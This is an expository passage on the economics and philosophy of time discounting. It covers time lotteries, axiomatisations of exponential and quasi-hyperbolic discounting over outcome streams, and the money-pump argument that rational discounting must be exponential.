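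A hyperbolic discounter who restarts the clock at each moment and averages x/(1 + k × delay) satisfies both axioms. To get exponential discounting, Webb strengthens the first axiom to conditional consistency, which requires today's preference between what will remain of two lotteries at a later date to match the choice made on that date. Let U(x, t) be the utility of outcome x after delay t. At moment b, a person who satisfies conditional consistency can still rank lotteries by the utilities U(x, t) they used at moment 0, with t now the date of the outcome. By time invariance, they can also use U(x, t − b). The two functions represent the same preferences over lotteries, so they differ only in zero and unit, and the neutral outcome fixes the zero. Hence U(x, t + b) = D(b)U(x, t) for every x and t, where D(b) is the change of unit. It follows that D(a + b) = D(a)D(b), which only exponential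 functions satisfy.

Time consistency for certain rewards would not be enough to guarantee discounted expected utility. A person could value each dated outcome at φ(δ^t u(x)), where φ is any increasing function, and rank lotteries by the average of these values. Their choices between certain rewards would still fit exponential discounting exactly. Webb requires only a measure of distance between outcomes and a countable dense subset of them, not that the set of outcomes be connected, but says that the theorems need a neutral outcome unless one changes the formula.

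### A prize on an uncertain date

In a time lottery, the prize is fixed and only the date is random. Discounted expected utility predicts that the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 prefers an even chance of getting the prize now or in week 10 to getting it for certain in week 5, although the average wait is the same. The random date has an average weight of (1 + 0.29)/2 = 0.64, compared with 0.44 for week 5. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 per week also prefers the random date, by 0.55 to 0.33. The size of the prize and the curvature of utility make no difference, since u(x) multiplies both weights.

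This holds for any convex D, one that falls steeply at first and more gently later, because moving a payoff earlier then adds more value than moving it later by the same amount removes. The exponential and hyperbolic functions are both convex. Pan credits Chesson and Viscusi (2003) with first noticing this for exponential discounting.

People often prefer a certain date to a random one. In an experiment with real incentives, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (*Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, 2020) found that almost all subjects violated the prediction of discounted expected utility at least once. A single violation could be a mistake, but Pan reports that most of the 196 subjects chose the certain date in most of the questions. Earlier surveys had mixed results. Most of the business owners and managers Chesson and Viscusi surveyed chose the random date, while the 146 managers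 in a 2007 survey by Onay and Öncüler tended to prefer the certain one.

Changing the discount function is not an easy way out. DeJarnette and colleagues define stochastic impatience as a preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. For example, an even chance of $100 now or $50 in week 10 should be better than an even chance of $50 now or $100 in week 10. Discounted expected utility always satisfies this. They prove that, in a very broad class of models, even one choice of a certain date over a random one with the same average implies a violation of stochastic impatience. As Pan restates the theorem, it also assumes that impatience never increases with delay. Under expected utility, the argument for a prize x in week 5 goes as follows:

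1. Find a smaller prize y that is as good now as x is in week 5.
2. Put both off by five weeks. Since impatience does not increase, x in week 10 is at least as good as y in week 5.
3. By stochastic impatience, an even chance of x now or y in week 5 is at least as good as an even chance of y now or x in week 5.
4. By step 1, the second of these lotteries is as good as x in week 5 for certain. By step 2, the first is no better than an even chance of x now or x in week 10.
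5. So the random date is at least as good as the certain one.

Step 1 requires a present equivalent, which exists if the outcomes are nonnegative sums of money, with zero as the neutral outcome. Pan does not assume a neutral outcome and replaces the independence axiom with a much weaker condition on 50–50 lotteries over two certain rewards, but he proves the result only for random dates that are close enough together.

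Someone who prefers a known date to a random one must therefore give up an assumption, and DeJarnette and colleagues offer two ways to do so. The first keeps stochastic impatience and applies the independence axiom to risks within a period, but relaxes the axiom across periods. The second gives up stochastic impatience and uses the formula φ(δ^t u(x)) with a strongly curved φ. For example, let φ(z) = −1/z, with δ = 0.9 per week and utility in hundreds of dollars. A certain $100 in week 5 is worth −1.69, more than the −1.93 for an even chance of receiving it now or in week 10. But the person also prefers an even chance of $50 now or $100 in week 10, worth −2.43, to an even chance of $100 now or $50 in week 10, worth −3.37. Most people would find this second preference odd. Pan cites a 2020 experiment by Lanier and colleagues that found support for stochastic impatience.

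Pan's own solution drops the assumption that impatience never increases. He replaces δ^t with a general discount function, which gives φ(D(t)u(x)), and shows that some functions of this form satisfy stochastic impatience and always imply a preference for the certain date. Their discount rates rise with delay, so they produce static reversals in the opposite direction from those under hyperbolic discounting. Several experimenters have reported such reversals, especially over short delays, but the evidence on how common they are is mixed.

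A neutral outcome, such as receiving nothing, has the same utility at every date, and this limits all these solutions that keep expected utility. For an expected utility maximiser to always prefer a certain date to a random one with the same average, the utility of a prize must fall at least as fast later as it does at first. This utility eventually drops below any fixed level, but a prize better than nothing can never have a lower utility than nothing. So if dates are unlimited and the neutral outcome has finite utility, the maximiser must prefer some random date to getting the prize on the average date for certain. The function −1/z avoids this by giving a prize of nothing a utility of minus infinity, and Pan's theorem avoids it by giving every outcome a positive value of v. There is no conflict over the limited dates of an experiment.

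### How chances and delays interact

Under discounted expected utility, giving two rewards the same chance of payment doesn't change which one a person prefers, because the chance multiplies both values and cancels. This is the mixing condition from the proof above, and Keren and Roelofsma tested it in 1995. They asked six groups of people to choose between 100 Dutch guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later, with two delays before the earlier payment and three chances of payment.

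| Chance that either reward is paid | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 82% | 37% |
| 90 percent | 54% | 25% |
| 50 percent | 39% | 33% |

When payment was certain, the share choosing the smaller reward fell by 45 percentage points when both rewards were moved further into the future, which is the usual static reversal. When the chance of payment was 50 percent, the share fell by only 6 points. Weber and Chapman replicated the result in a 2005 experiment. Discounted expected utility cannot explain this difference with any discount function, whether exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic.

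Gerber and Rohde (2013), in *Weighted Temporal Utility*, list further choices that Baucells and Heukamp reported in 2012:

| First option | Second option | Most people chose |
|---|---|---|
| €9 now | 80% chance of €12 now | €9 |
| 10% chance of €9 now | 8% chance of €12 now | Chance of €12 |
| €9 in three months | 80% chance of €12 in three months | Chance of €12 |
| €100 in a month | 90% chance of €100 now | €100 in a month |
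| €5 in a month | 90% chance of €5 now | Chance of €5 now |

The second row divides both chances in the first by ten, so the choices in these two rows violate expected utility even without a delay. This is the common ratio effect, which psychologists call the certainty effect when one of the original options is certain. The first and third rows show that a delay can affect choices in the same way as a lower chance, so risk attitudes can vary with the date. In the last two rows, a month's delay matters less than losing a tenth of the chance when the prize is €100, but more when it is €5. Under discounted expected utility, the reduction in chance that is equivalent to the delay depends only on D, so it must be the same for both prizes.

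### Decreasing impatience from doubt

Halevy proposed in 2008 that decreasing impatience and the certainty effect have a common cause. Only the present is certain, since a promised payment may fail or the person may die before it arrives. Suppose the chance of this is a constant r per period, so that a payment after t periods arrives with probability (1 − r)^t. If the person weights a probability p by g(p) instead of p itself, and also discounts by a constant δ, the total weight on a payment is

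D(t) = δ^t g((1 − r)^t).

When g(p) = p, this is exponential discounting at a higher rate, so a constant risk alone does not cause reversals for someone who maximises expected utility. Reversals arise if g gives extra weight to certainty.

Suppose r is 1 percent per week, δ = 1 and utility is linear. Let g(1) = 1 and g(p) = 0.9p for any lower chance, so any doubt reduces the value by a tenth. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 in four weeks is worth 110 × 0.961 × 0.9 = 95.1, so the person takes the $100. If the two rewards are 26 and 30 weeks away, they are worth 69.3 and 73.2, and the person prefers the $110. If week 26 arrives and the promise still stands, the $100 is certain, so the person takes it. The weights are the same as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99. Other functions g produce other discount functions. For example, with g(p) = 1/(1 − c ln p) and a payment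 that survives to date t with probability e^(−rt), D is the hyperbola 1/(1 + crt).

This person and an ordinary quasi-hyperbolic discounter with the same β and δ can choose differently between lotteries. If each reward has only a 50 percent chance of payment, $100 now is no longer certain. It is worth 45 and the $110 is worth 47.5, so the person waits. The example matches the majority choice in five of Keren and Roelofsma's six groups. The exception is the group with a 90 percent chance and an immediate option, where the example predicts waiting but 54 percent took the 100 guilders. The example also matches the first four rows of Baucells and Heukamp's choices. Consistent with this, Reddinger found that workers showed far more present bias when the immediate consequence was certain.

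Halevy claimed that decreasing impatience and the common ratio effect are equivalent. Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, a comment on the paper, showed that one direction of the equivalence fails, and proposed a different matching. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, then corrected both earlier accounts. For single rewards on continuous dates, assuming that a constant risk of non-payment is the person's only reason to discount, they prove three equivalences:

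- A person satisfies the independence axiom for chances of a single prize exactly when their preferences between dated rewards never reverse as time passes.
- They show the certainty effect exactly when indifference between an immediate reward and a later, larger one implies that, at every earlier moment, they preferred to wait.
- They show the common ratio effect exactly when the same holds for indifference at any moment, including when the smaller reward is still some way off.

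The quasi-hyperbolic function gives the second pattern and the hyperbola gives the third. The proof treats delay as a risk that the promises may not survive. Making the choice a week earlier multiplies the probability of each payment by the chance that the promises survive that week. Under the independence axiom, this change should not affect the choice.

For streams of consumption in whole periods, the link between decreasing impatience and the certainty effect is weaker. Halevy defined decreasing impatience by comparing only one-period waits, and Chakraborty and colleagues give a counterexample in which decreasing impatience holds but the certainty effect does not. They recover a slightly weaker certainty effect by comparing waits of every length. If the risk of non-payment varies with the calendar date, static and dynamic reversals no longer coincide.

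Halevy's account cannot explain the last two rows of Baucells and Heukamp's table together. In his formula, the choice between a sure reward in a month and a 90 percent chance of the same reward now depends on r, δ and g, but not on the size of the reward.

### Letting utility change with the date

Gerber and Rohde's weighted temporal utility allows for this difference. It assigns the value w(p, t)v(x, t) to a lottery that pays x at date t with probability p and nothing otherwise. The weight w combines probability and delay into one psychological distance, and the utility v may vary with the date. Discounted expected utility is the special case in which w(p, t) = p × D(t) and v(x, t) = u(x).

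Gerber and Rohde derive the formula from two main conditions. The first is a hexagon condition on chances and outcomes for immediate lotteries. The second requires a delay to affect chances in the same way for every outcome. For example, suppose €20 in a year is as good as €15 now when both are certain, and a 50 percent chance of the €20 is as good as a 40 percent chance of the €15. If a certain €200 in a year is as good as a certain €170 now, then a 50 percent chance of the €200 must be as good as a 40 percent chance of the €170.

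Utility can depend on the date because people add a reward to the consumption they already expect. In Gerber and Rohde's main example, v(x, t) = u(b_t + x) − u(b_t), where b_t is consumption at date t without the reward. A person who expects to be richer later gets less utility from an extra €5 then, which can cause a static reversal. If they forecast b_t correctly and their weight on delay is exponential, they still carry out their plans, since b_t depends on the calendar date rather than on when they choose.

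To match the majority choices, Gerber and Rohde set b_t at €100 now and €105 later, with square-root utility and w(p, t) = e^(−(−ln p + 0.023t)^0.65), where t is in weeks. A week's delay has the same effect on w as reducing the chance by about 2 percent. With these numbers, the formula reproduces all five choices in Baucells and Heukamp's table and the majority choices of the three guilder groups that Gerber and Rohde include. The fit is fragile, though. At a 50 percent chance, for example, 100 guilders now has a value of 0.9369 and 110 guilders in four weeks has a value of 0.9373. Because Gerber and Rohde chose the numbers to match these choices, the example doesn't show that the formula would predict new ones.

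## Discounted utility for streams of outcomes

Decisions such as how much to save affect many dates, so they are choices between streams. A stream gives x₀ now, x₁ after one period, x₂ after two, and so on. Discounted utility values a stream at

D(0)u(x₀) + D(1)u(x₁) + D(2)u(x₂) + …

For example, the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week and linear utility values $100 in week 4 and $200 in week 12 at $50 each now. Receiving both is therefore as good as receiving $100 now.

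### Independence between dates

Suppose two streams both pay $500 in week 2 and differ only in weeks 0 and 1. The $500 adds D(2)u(500) to both sums, so anyone who maximises the sum would have the same preference if both streams paid nothing in week 2. Joint independence requires that the preference between any two streams not depend on the outcomes at dates where they agree.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that joint independence and a few other conditions imply that a sum V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … represents the preferences, with a separate utility function for each date. The other conditions are that the outcome space is connected and has a countable dense subset, that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that at least three dates matter. A date matters if changing the outcome on that date alone can make a stream better or worse. The utility functions are unique up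 to adding a constant to each and multiplying all of them by the same positive number.

Dated outcomes needed the Thomsen condition because they have only two parts, an amount and a date. Streams with only two dates need it too, but with a third date, joint independence implies it. Let (a, q, s) be a stream with a on the first date, q on the second and s on the third. If (a, q, s) ~ (b, p, s) and (b, r, s) ~ (c, q, s), the Thomsen condition for the first two dates requires (a, r, s) ~ (c, p, s).

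1. Find an outcome t for the third date such that (a, q, t) ~ (b, q, s). Connectedness supplies one if the difference between a and b is small enough.
2. By joint independence, we can replace s by t in the first indifference, which gives (a, q, t) ~ (b, p, t). Combining this with step 1 gives (b, q, s) ~ (b, p, t), and replacing b by c gives (c, q, s) ~ (c, p, t).
3. Replacing q by r in step 1 gives (a, r, t) ~ (b, r, s).
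4. By transitivity, (a, r, t) ~ (b, r, s) ~ (c, q, s) ~ (c, p, t). Replacing t by s on both sides gives the result.

### The same utility on every date

Debreu's formula allows a person's utility function to change from date to date. Discounted utility requires every V_t to be a multiple of a single function u, plus a constant, so that differences in utility compare the same way on every date.

Suppose a person values x hundred dollars at √x today and at 0.9^t × x/2 in t years. Today, a rise from nothing to $100 is worth as much as a rise from $100 to $400. On any later date, the second rise is worth three times as much as the first, so no single utility function u fits all dates. This person prefers $100 today (worth 1) to $200 in one year (worth 0.9), but prefers $200 in two years (worth 0.81) to $100 in one year (worth 0.45). Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement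 of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that a reversal of this kind can come from a change in utility, with no extra drop in the discount function.

Their trade-off consistency axiom excludes such people. Suppose a rise from a to b today and a rise from c to d today each exactly make up for the same later loss. The two rises are then equally valuable today, and the axiom requires them to be equally valuable later.

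### Wanting variety

Joint independence looks doubtful when outcomes on nearby dates affect each other. Suppose someone who has curry for lunch would rather have fish than curry for dinner, but after fish for lunch would rather have curry. Joint independence requires the same preference between the dinners whatever the person had for lunch. No sum of utilities for each meal can represent these preferences, because fish at dinner would need both a higher and a lower utility than curry. As Montiel Olea and Strzalecki note, separating the dates also rules out habit formation, in which past consumption changes how much people want now.

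Redescribing the outcome as "fish after curry" does not solve the problem, because Debreu's theorem requires that any outcome can occur on a date regardless of what occurs on the others, and "fish after curry" cannot follow fish. Lengthening the periods can help. If an outcome is a whole day's menu, its utility can include the variety within that day, but the problem returns if the person also dislikes eating the same dinner two days running.

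Joint independence is therefore easier to accept for total spending in each year than for single meals. Even with yearly totals, someone used to a high income may need more money next year to be as well off as someone who is not. Experimenters who measure discounting with food or work use short periods, so they rely on the axiom where it is least plausible unless they keep the outcomes on surrounding dates the same in every option.

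### Stationarity and the exponential sum

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) derived impatience from a few axioms about infinite streams. Under the central axiom, stationarity, if two streams start with the same outcome, dropping that outcome and moving everything else one period earlier does not change the preference between them.

In their 2008 simplification of Koopmans's theorem, Bleichrodt and colleagues assume independence only for the first two periods, so how a person trades off today against tomorrow must not depend on what happens afterwards. Stationarity extends this independence to the other periods.

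1. Putting the same outcome in front of two streams changes no preference. So if the first two periods are independent of the rest, the second and third are too, and so on for every neighbouring pair.
2. For the same reason, preferences over everything from the second period onwards do not depend on the first outcome. This also holds from any later period onwards.
3. A theorem by William Gorman shows that these overlapping cases imply joint independence. Preferences over streams that eventually become constant therefore have the form V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + ….
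4. By stationarity, V₁(x₀) + V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … ranks streams in the same way. The two formulas can differ only in their unit and zeros, so V₁ = δV₀, V₂ = δV₁ and so on, if we set the zeros to match. Writing u for V₀ gives V_t = δ^t u.

Stationarity thus gives a single utility function and a constant discount rate, but it does not guarantee that δ is below 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore add tail robustness, the condition that sufficiently distant outcomes cannot overturn a strict preference. Without it, someone could satisfy their other axioms and still prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an endless life.

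Bleichrodt and colleagues also correct a problem in Koopmans's proof. Koopmans required preferences over all streams, which unintentionally implied that utility has an upper limit. If u has no upper limit, some stream has utilities that grow as fast as 1/δ^t, and its discounted sum is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow any continuous u and rank only streams whose discounted sum is finite. These are the streams that satisfy tail robustness and are exactly as good as some constant stream, and neither condition refers to utility.

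### Axioms for quasi-hyperbolic discounting

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter violates stationarity only when one of the dates is the present. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki therefore apply the axiom from the second period onwards. If two streams share their first two outcomes, dropping the second and moving the later ones forward must not change the preference. The independence of the first two periods no longer spreads by itself, so they also assume it for the second and third. With technical axioms like those of Bleichrodt and colleagues, this gives

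u(x₀) + δv(x₁) + δ²v(x₂) + …

The utility function v for later periods may differ from u. Trade-off consistency implies that v = βu, and another axiom keeps β at or below 1. Under that axiom, if a person is indifferent between getting a larger reward followed by a smaller one and getting them in the reverse order, both starting next period, then they cannot prefer getting the smaller reward first when both options start now.

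Montiel Olea and Strzalecki also offer an axiom about compensation as an alternative to trade-off consistency. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, the weight on period 1 is βδ times the weight on today, and the weight on period 3 is δ² times the weight on period 1. If β = δ, these ratios are equal, so the person trades off today against period 1 exactly as they trade off period 1 against period 3. If β = δ + δ², the same holds with periods 3 and 4 together in place of period 3. The axiom requires that the same set of later periods works for every choice of outcomes. Such a set always exists if δ is at least one half.

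Hayashi axiomatised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 2003 using lotteries over whole streams. According to Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, this approach relies heavily on expected utility and uses the same function to represent both attitudes to risk and the wish to spread consumption evenly over time.

Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, considers streams with a separate lottery in each period. The main axiom is that the preference between two streams does not change when both are mixed with a third, period by period and in the same proportions. With standard axioms, this gives a weighted sum of utilities with the same utility function in every period, without Debreu's theorem or trade-off consistency. Adding stationarity makes the weights exponential. Assuming stationarity only from the second period, along with an axiom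 for present bias, makes them quasi-hyperbolic. Assuming it only from a later period allows several early drops in the weights before the discount rate becomes constant.

The mixing axiom comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where possible states of the world take the place of periods. Anchugina asks whether the axiom is as compelling for time, since only one state occurs but every period does. The axiom implies joint independence, so the person who wants dinner to be different from lunch violates the mixing axiom too.

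### Weights of any shape

Without stationarity, a weighted sum can have any positive weights. Harvey's *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning* (1986) uses such a sum to evaluate public policies. Its conditions include independence between periods and a requirement that comparisons of trade-offs be the same in every period, which serves the same purpose as trade-off consistency.

Harvey considers a further condition, that trade-offs between two periods depend only on the ratio of their numbers, counting the present as period 1. A person then trades off period 10 against period 20 in the same way as period 1 against period 2. Under this condition, the weight on period n is 1/n^r for some positive r. Since period n comes after a delay of n − 1, this is the generalised hyperbola with α = 1 and β = r. With r = 1, period 200 has a weight of 0.005, more than 80 times its weight under exponential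 discounting at 5 percent per period.

Harvey's later *Proportional Discounting of Future Costs and Benefits* (1995) again starts from arbitrary weights, then adds a condition that makes them ratios of two straight-line functions of time (linear fractional). If such a weight is 1 at present and falls towards zero, it must be the simple hyperbola 1/(1 + kt).

Under these hyperbolic weights, a preference between two streams can reverse more than once as a common delay to both streams grows. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 chooses between $210 in week 4 and a stream that pays $80 now and $150 in week 12.

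| Extra delay to every payment | Value of $80 and $150 | Value of $210 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.50 | 105.00 | $80 and $150 |
| 10 weeks | 45.93 | 46.67 | $210 |
| 50 weeks | 15.02 | 14.48 | $80 and $150 |

The preference switches at delays of 4 and 20 weeks. A hyperbolic discounter choosing between two single rewards can switch only once. Anchugina's work on one-switch functions shows that if lengthening a common delay reverses the ranking of any two finite streams at most once, the discount function D must be either a weighted sum of two exponentials or (1 + ct)e^(−rt).

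### Measuring the exponent

Choices between streams can determine the power c, which choices between single dated outcomes cannot. Suppose an experimenter knows from choices between dated outcomes that a person's preferences fit D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t)^c and u(x) = x^c, with t in weeks, but does not know c. For any c, $100 in week 4 is as good as $50 now, and so is $200 in week 12. The experimenter asks what immediate sum P is as good as receiving both delayed payments. If the person adds up discounted utilities, 2 × 50^c = P^c, so c = ln 2/ln(P/50). An answer of $100 means c = 1, and $70.71 means c = 2.

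Preferences over streams also determine δ under exponential discounting, and Montiel Olea and Strzalecki use them to measure both δ and β without working out utility. Suppose a person prefers one ice cream in period 1 and two in each of periods 25 and 26 over two in period 1 and one in each of the later periods, but has the opposite preference when the later periods are 37 and 38. The difference in utility between one ice cream and two cancels from each comparison, leaving δ²⁴ + δ²⁵ ≥ 1 ≥ δ³⁶ + δ³⁷, so δ is between about 0.972 and 0.981. Similar questions in which the first ice cream is immediate then give bounds on β.

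Montiel Olea and Strzalecki tried this online with imaginary money and ice cream. After comprehension checks, 336 of 502 participants in the money version and 444 of 503 in the ice cream version switched at most once in each list, as the theory requires. A high proportion of these people had β above 1, which means bias towards the future. Because the rewards were imaginary, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki treat the result as a trial of the method.

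Lotteries can also determine c, but they may give a different value. Harvey allows a person to rank lotteries over streams by the average of f(V), where V is the weighted sum and f is any continuous, increasing function. If f is the square root, utility is linear, and the person's weights for streams are 1/(1 + 0.25t), then $100 in week 4 is as good as a 71 percent chance of $100 now. An experimenter who assumed discounted expected utility would conclude that D(4) = 0.71, although the weight in the person's choices between streams is 0.5.

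The two methods always agree only if f is linear. In that case, a person is indifferent between a 50-50 gamble on doing well in both periods or badly in both, and a 50-50 gamble on doing well in only the first period or only the second. Harvey notes that people may prefer the second gamble because it avoids the catastrophe of two bad periods.

### Streams without end

Suppose a stream pays $100 every week forever, starting now. With linear utility, an exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 values it at $500, and a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 values it at $8,020. With the simple hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), the sum has no limit. From t = 1 onwards, each discount factor is at least 1/(1 + k) times 1/t, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit because 1/3 + 1/4 exceeds a half, as does the sum of the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on.

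With k = 0.25 per week, the sum grows slowly:

| Payments continue for | Value now |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,111 |
| 10 years | $2,003 |
| 100 years | $2,920 |
| 1,000 years | $3,841 |

Each tenfold extension of the stream adds about $920 to its value. Payments of $100 a week and $101 a week forever both have infinite value, so the formula cannot represent a preference for the larger payment. Comparing running totals would restore that preference, but with the odd consequence that this person, who values $100 in a year at about $7, would give up any sum today for an extra dollar every week forever.

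The generalised hyperbola (1 + αt)^(−β/α) gives an endless constant stream a finite value only if β is greater than α. If the stream arrives continuously at one unit of utility per period, its total value is then 1/(β − α). The exponent c therefore determines whether the value is finite. Hyperbolic discounters with c = 1 and c = 2 make the same choices between dated outcomes, but only the second gives $100 a week for ever a finite value, about $213 now. However, c above 1 makes each extra dollar worth more than the last, whereas economists usually assume it is worth less.

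In *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, Harvey and Østerdal (2011) derive an integral of D(t)u(x) from conditions on preferences. For a finite horizon, the discount function D can be any positive function that never rises. For an infinite horizon, their conditions imply that the integral of D is finite. The integral of 1/(1 + kt) up to date T is ln(1 + kT)/k, which grows without bound as T increases, so a simple hyperbolic discounter must violate at least one of the conditions. Harvey's 1986 model allows slowly falling weights by ranking only streams whose weighted sums converge. When the model's parameter r is 1, this excludes a constant stream of anything better than a standard amount, whose utility Harvey sets to zero.

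Growth makes the problem worse. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and utility is linear, an exponential discounter's sum is finite as long as δ is below about 0.98. Every generalised hyperbola with a positive α gives an infinite sum, even if β is greater than α, because its discount rate eventually drops below 2 percent. Anyone who uses hyperbolic weights to evaluate a policy with no end date therefore has to choose a horizon, and the policy's value may depend heavily on that choice. A person planning for a limited lifetime does not have this problem.

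## The argument that rational discounting must be exponential

The representation theorems establish which preferences a formula can fit, not which preferences a person ought to have. Neither Samuelson nor Fishburn and Rubinstein argued that people ought to discount exponentially. Many economists nevertheless treat exponential discounting as the rational way to discount, and Callender cites a textbook that calls Fishburn and Rubinstein's conditions the "axioms of rationality for time discounting". The usual reason is that people whose preferences reverse as time passes can lose money by acting on them.

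### A trader who charges twice

Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week and linear utility holds a promise of $100 in week 10. In week 0 a trader offers to exchange it for a promise of $110 in week 11, and in week 10 offers to reverse the exchange.

| When | The person holds | Its value to them | The trader offers | Its value to them | Highest fee they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
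| Week 0 | $100 in week 10 | $28.57 | $110 in week 11 | $29.33 | $0.76 |
| Week 10 | $110 in week 11 | $88 | $100 now | $100 | $12 |

If the trader charges 50 cents for the first exchange and $10 for the second, the person accepts both. They end up with the same $100 in week 10 that they started with, less $10.50 in fees. An exponential discounter never pays both fees, because if they preferred the $110 when asked in week 0, they still prefer it in week 10.

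The trader has to know that the person's preference will switch, and roughly how much the person will pay before and after the switch. The person has to be naive, which in this literature means wrongly expecting to stick to their present plans. Otherwise they would not pay for an exchange they were going to undo.

The trader also needs to have no competitors. In week 10 the trader pays $90 for a promise of $110 in a week. A rival who can borrow at 0.1 percent a week would pay up to $109.89 for the same promise, so competition would get the person almost $110 immediately. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves more generally that, in a competitive market, consumers whose preferences are separable over time never take part in a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their future behaviour. An earlier version (Yariv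 and Laibson, 2004) adds trading costs and finds that such losses are then plausible only for people who misjudge their future behaviour.

### A person who looks ahead

Strotz described two things people can do if they foresee a change of mind. They can bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If they can't, they can choose the best of the plans that they will actually carry out.

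Suppose that in week 0 the hyperbolic discounter must choose between $87 in week 8, which is worth $29 to them now, and the right to decide in week 10 between $100 immediately and $110 a week later.

- A naive person expects to wait for the $110, so they value the right at $29.33 and choose it. In week 10 they take the $100, which was worth only $28.57 to them in week 0.
- A forward-looking person knows that they will take the $100, so they value the right at $28.57 and choose the $87.
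- A person who can bind themselves chooses the right and commits to the $110.

Foresight does not always change what people do. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and forward-looking people save the same amounts if their utility is the logarithm of consumption.

A forward-looking person refuses the trader's first exchange, but can still lose money to a trader if they cannot commit in advance to refusing later offers. Suppose they already hold a promise of $110 in week 11, and the trader announces that in week 10 he will offer to exchange it for $100 less a $10 fee. The person knows they will accept, because in week 10 they will value the promise at $88, less than the $90 they would receive. In week 0, however, $90 in week 10 is worth $25.71 to them, compared with $29.33 for the $110 in week 11. They would therefore pay the trader up to $3.62 to stay away, and would end up with the same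 promise but less money.

This second case matters because Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes such arguments as ones in which a clever bookie exploits a person without knowing more than that person does. The trader who charges two fees knows more than the naive person, whose loss may show only that they are ignorant of their own future preferences. The forward-looking person knows as much as the trader and still pays and gets nothing in return. The exploitation argument therefore also applies to forward-looking hyperbolic discounters, but only if they can neither bind themselves nor find another buyer.

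### Callender's reconstruction

Even if the exploitation argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that rational discounting must be time-consistent. The person in the earlier example who discounts hyperbolically by calendar date would pay the first 50 cents, but in week 10 they would value the $110 at $102.67 and refuse to change back. An argument that rational discounting must be exponential also has to show that this person's discounting is irrational.

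Callender supplies the missing step by adding an argument for time invariance:

1. Rational preferences do not leave a person open to exploitation.
2. Preferences that violate time consistency do leave a person open to exploitation, so rational preferences are time consistent.
3. An outcome's bare position in time is an arbitrary feature, and rational preferences do not depend on arbitrary features. Rational preferences are therefore time invariant.
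4. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.
5. Stationarity and Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms imply exponential discounting.

The last two steps are theorems, so the dispute is about the first three. Callender thinks this is the best available case for exponential discounting, but he rejects it because he finds the arguments for both consistency and invariance unconvincing.

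### Whether exploitable preferences are irrational

Philosophers have long debated a similar claim about beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all, and people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can find each bet in such a set acceptable. Some philosophers conclude that these people are irrational, and others conclude only that they should avoid bookmakers who would exploit them. Callender gives the second kind of reply to the argument about preferences. A trader can exploit a person's switch only by knowing when it will happen and at what prices. A person with good reason to think they will never meet such a trader has little reason to change their preferences.

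The possible loss can also be tiny. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer version of Callender's 2023 paper, compares someone who discounts by 5 percent in every period with someone who does so in every period but one, when the rate is 4.99 percent. To exploit the second person, a trader must find two rewards a period apart, with the sooner worth between 95 and 95.01 percent of the later. If the later reward is $100, the two fees total less than one cent.

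The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 can lose more than $12 on a similar sum, so this reply works much better for people whose discounting is nearly exponential. Some losses also don't require a trader. Someone who buys a gym membership every January and stops going every February pays for a plan they don't carry out, and gyms sell such memberships without knowing anything about the individual customer.

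Some philosophers simply accept the first premise. Ahmed, in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, holds that being exploitable makes a form of discounting irrational, and rejects one defence of discounting because it would justify such a form. Richard Pettigrew, however, argues that many defences of the Dutch book argument for beliefs do not carry over to preferences. The premise is most plausible when it concerns actual losses that a person could foresee and easily avoid.

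### Changing tastes

Callender's other objection to time consistency is that people change. Their tastes develop, and they learn and forget things. We would find it strange if someone said they had bought a bright orange car because they preferred orange ten years earlier. People's earlier preferences about today also depended on what they expected to happen, while their preferences now depend on what did happen.

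One response is to require only that a person's ultimate preferences be consistent. Callender once preferred coffee ice cream and now prefers chocolate, but he has always preferred whichever flavour he would enjoy most. Similarly, the Nigerian farmers who moved vouchers to the sooner date after losing most of their wealth may always have wanted to discount at one rate when well off and at another when poor. Brian Hedden considered and rejected this proposal. Callender objects that economists could never test it, because they can redescribe any change in preference as the result of some constant ultimate preference.

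Another response is to follow a person's preferences about their own preferences. Callender thinks coffee ice cream is more sophisticated and would like to be a sophisticated person, so perhaps he should keep choosing it. Pettigrew asks why such higher-order preferences should always take priority, since experience often corrects them.

These difficulties do not excuse the hyperbolic discounter in the trader's example. This person applies the same function, 1/(1 + 0.25t), in week 0 and week 10, values money the same way and has learned nothing new, so only the date has changed. A defender of exponential discounting can therefore require time consistency only of people whose tastes and information stay the same, and still call the hyperbolic discounter irrational.

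Callender grants something close to this. He agrees that exponential discounting is the right standard when a person will change little during the wait, as in the eight hours after they set an alarm for the next morning. He thinks such situations are rare. But choices about getting up, drinking or starting work often involve short waits, and experimenters find the strongest present bias in choices about work and consumption. His concession may therefore apply to many of the reversals that people regret.

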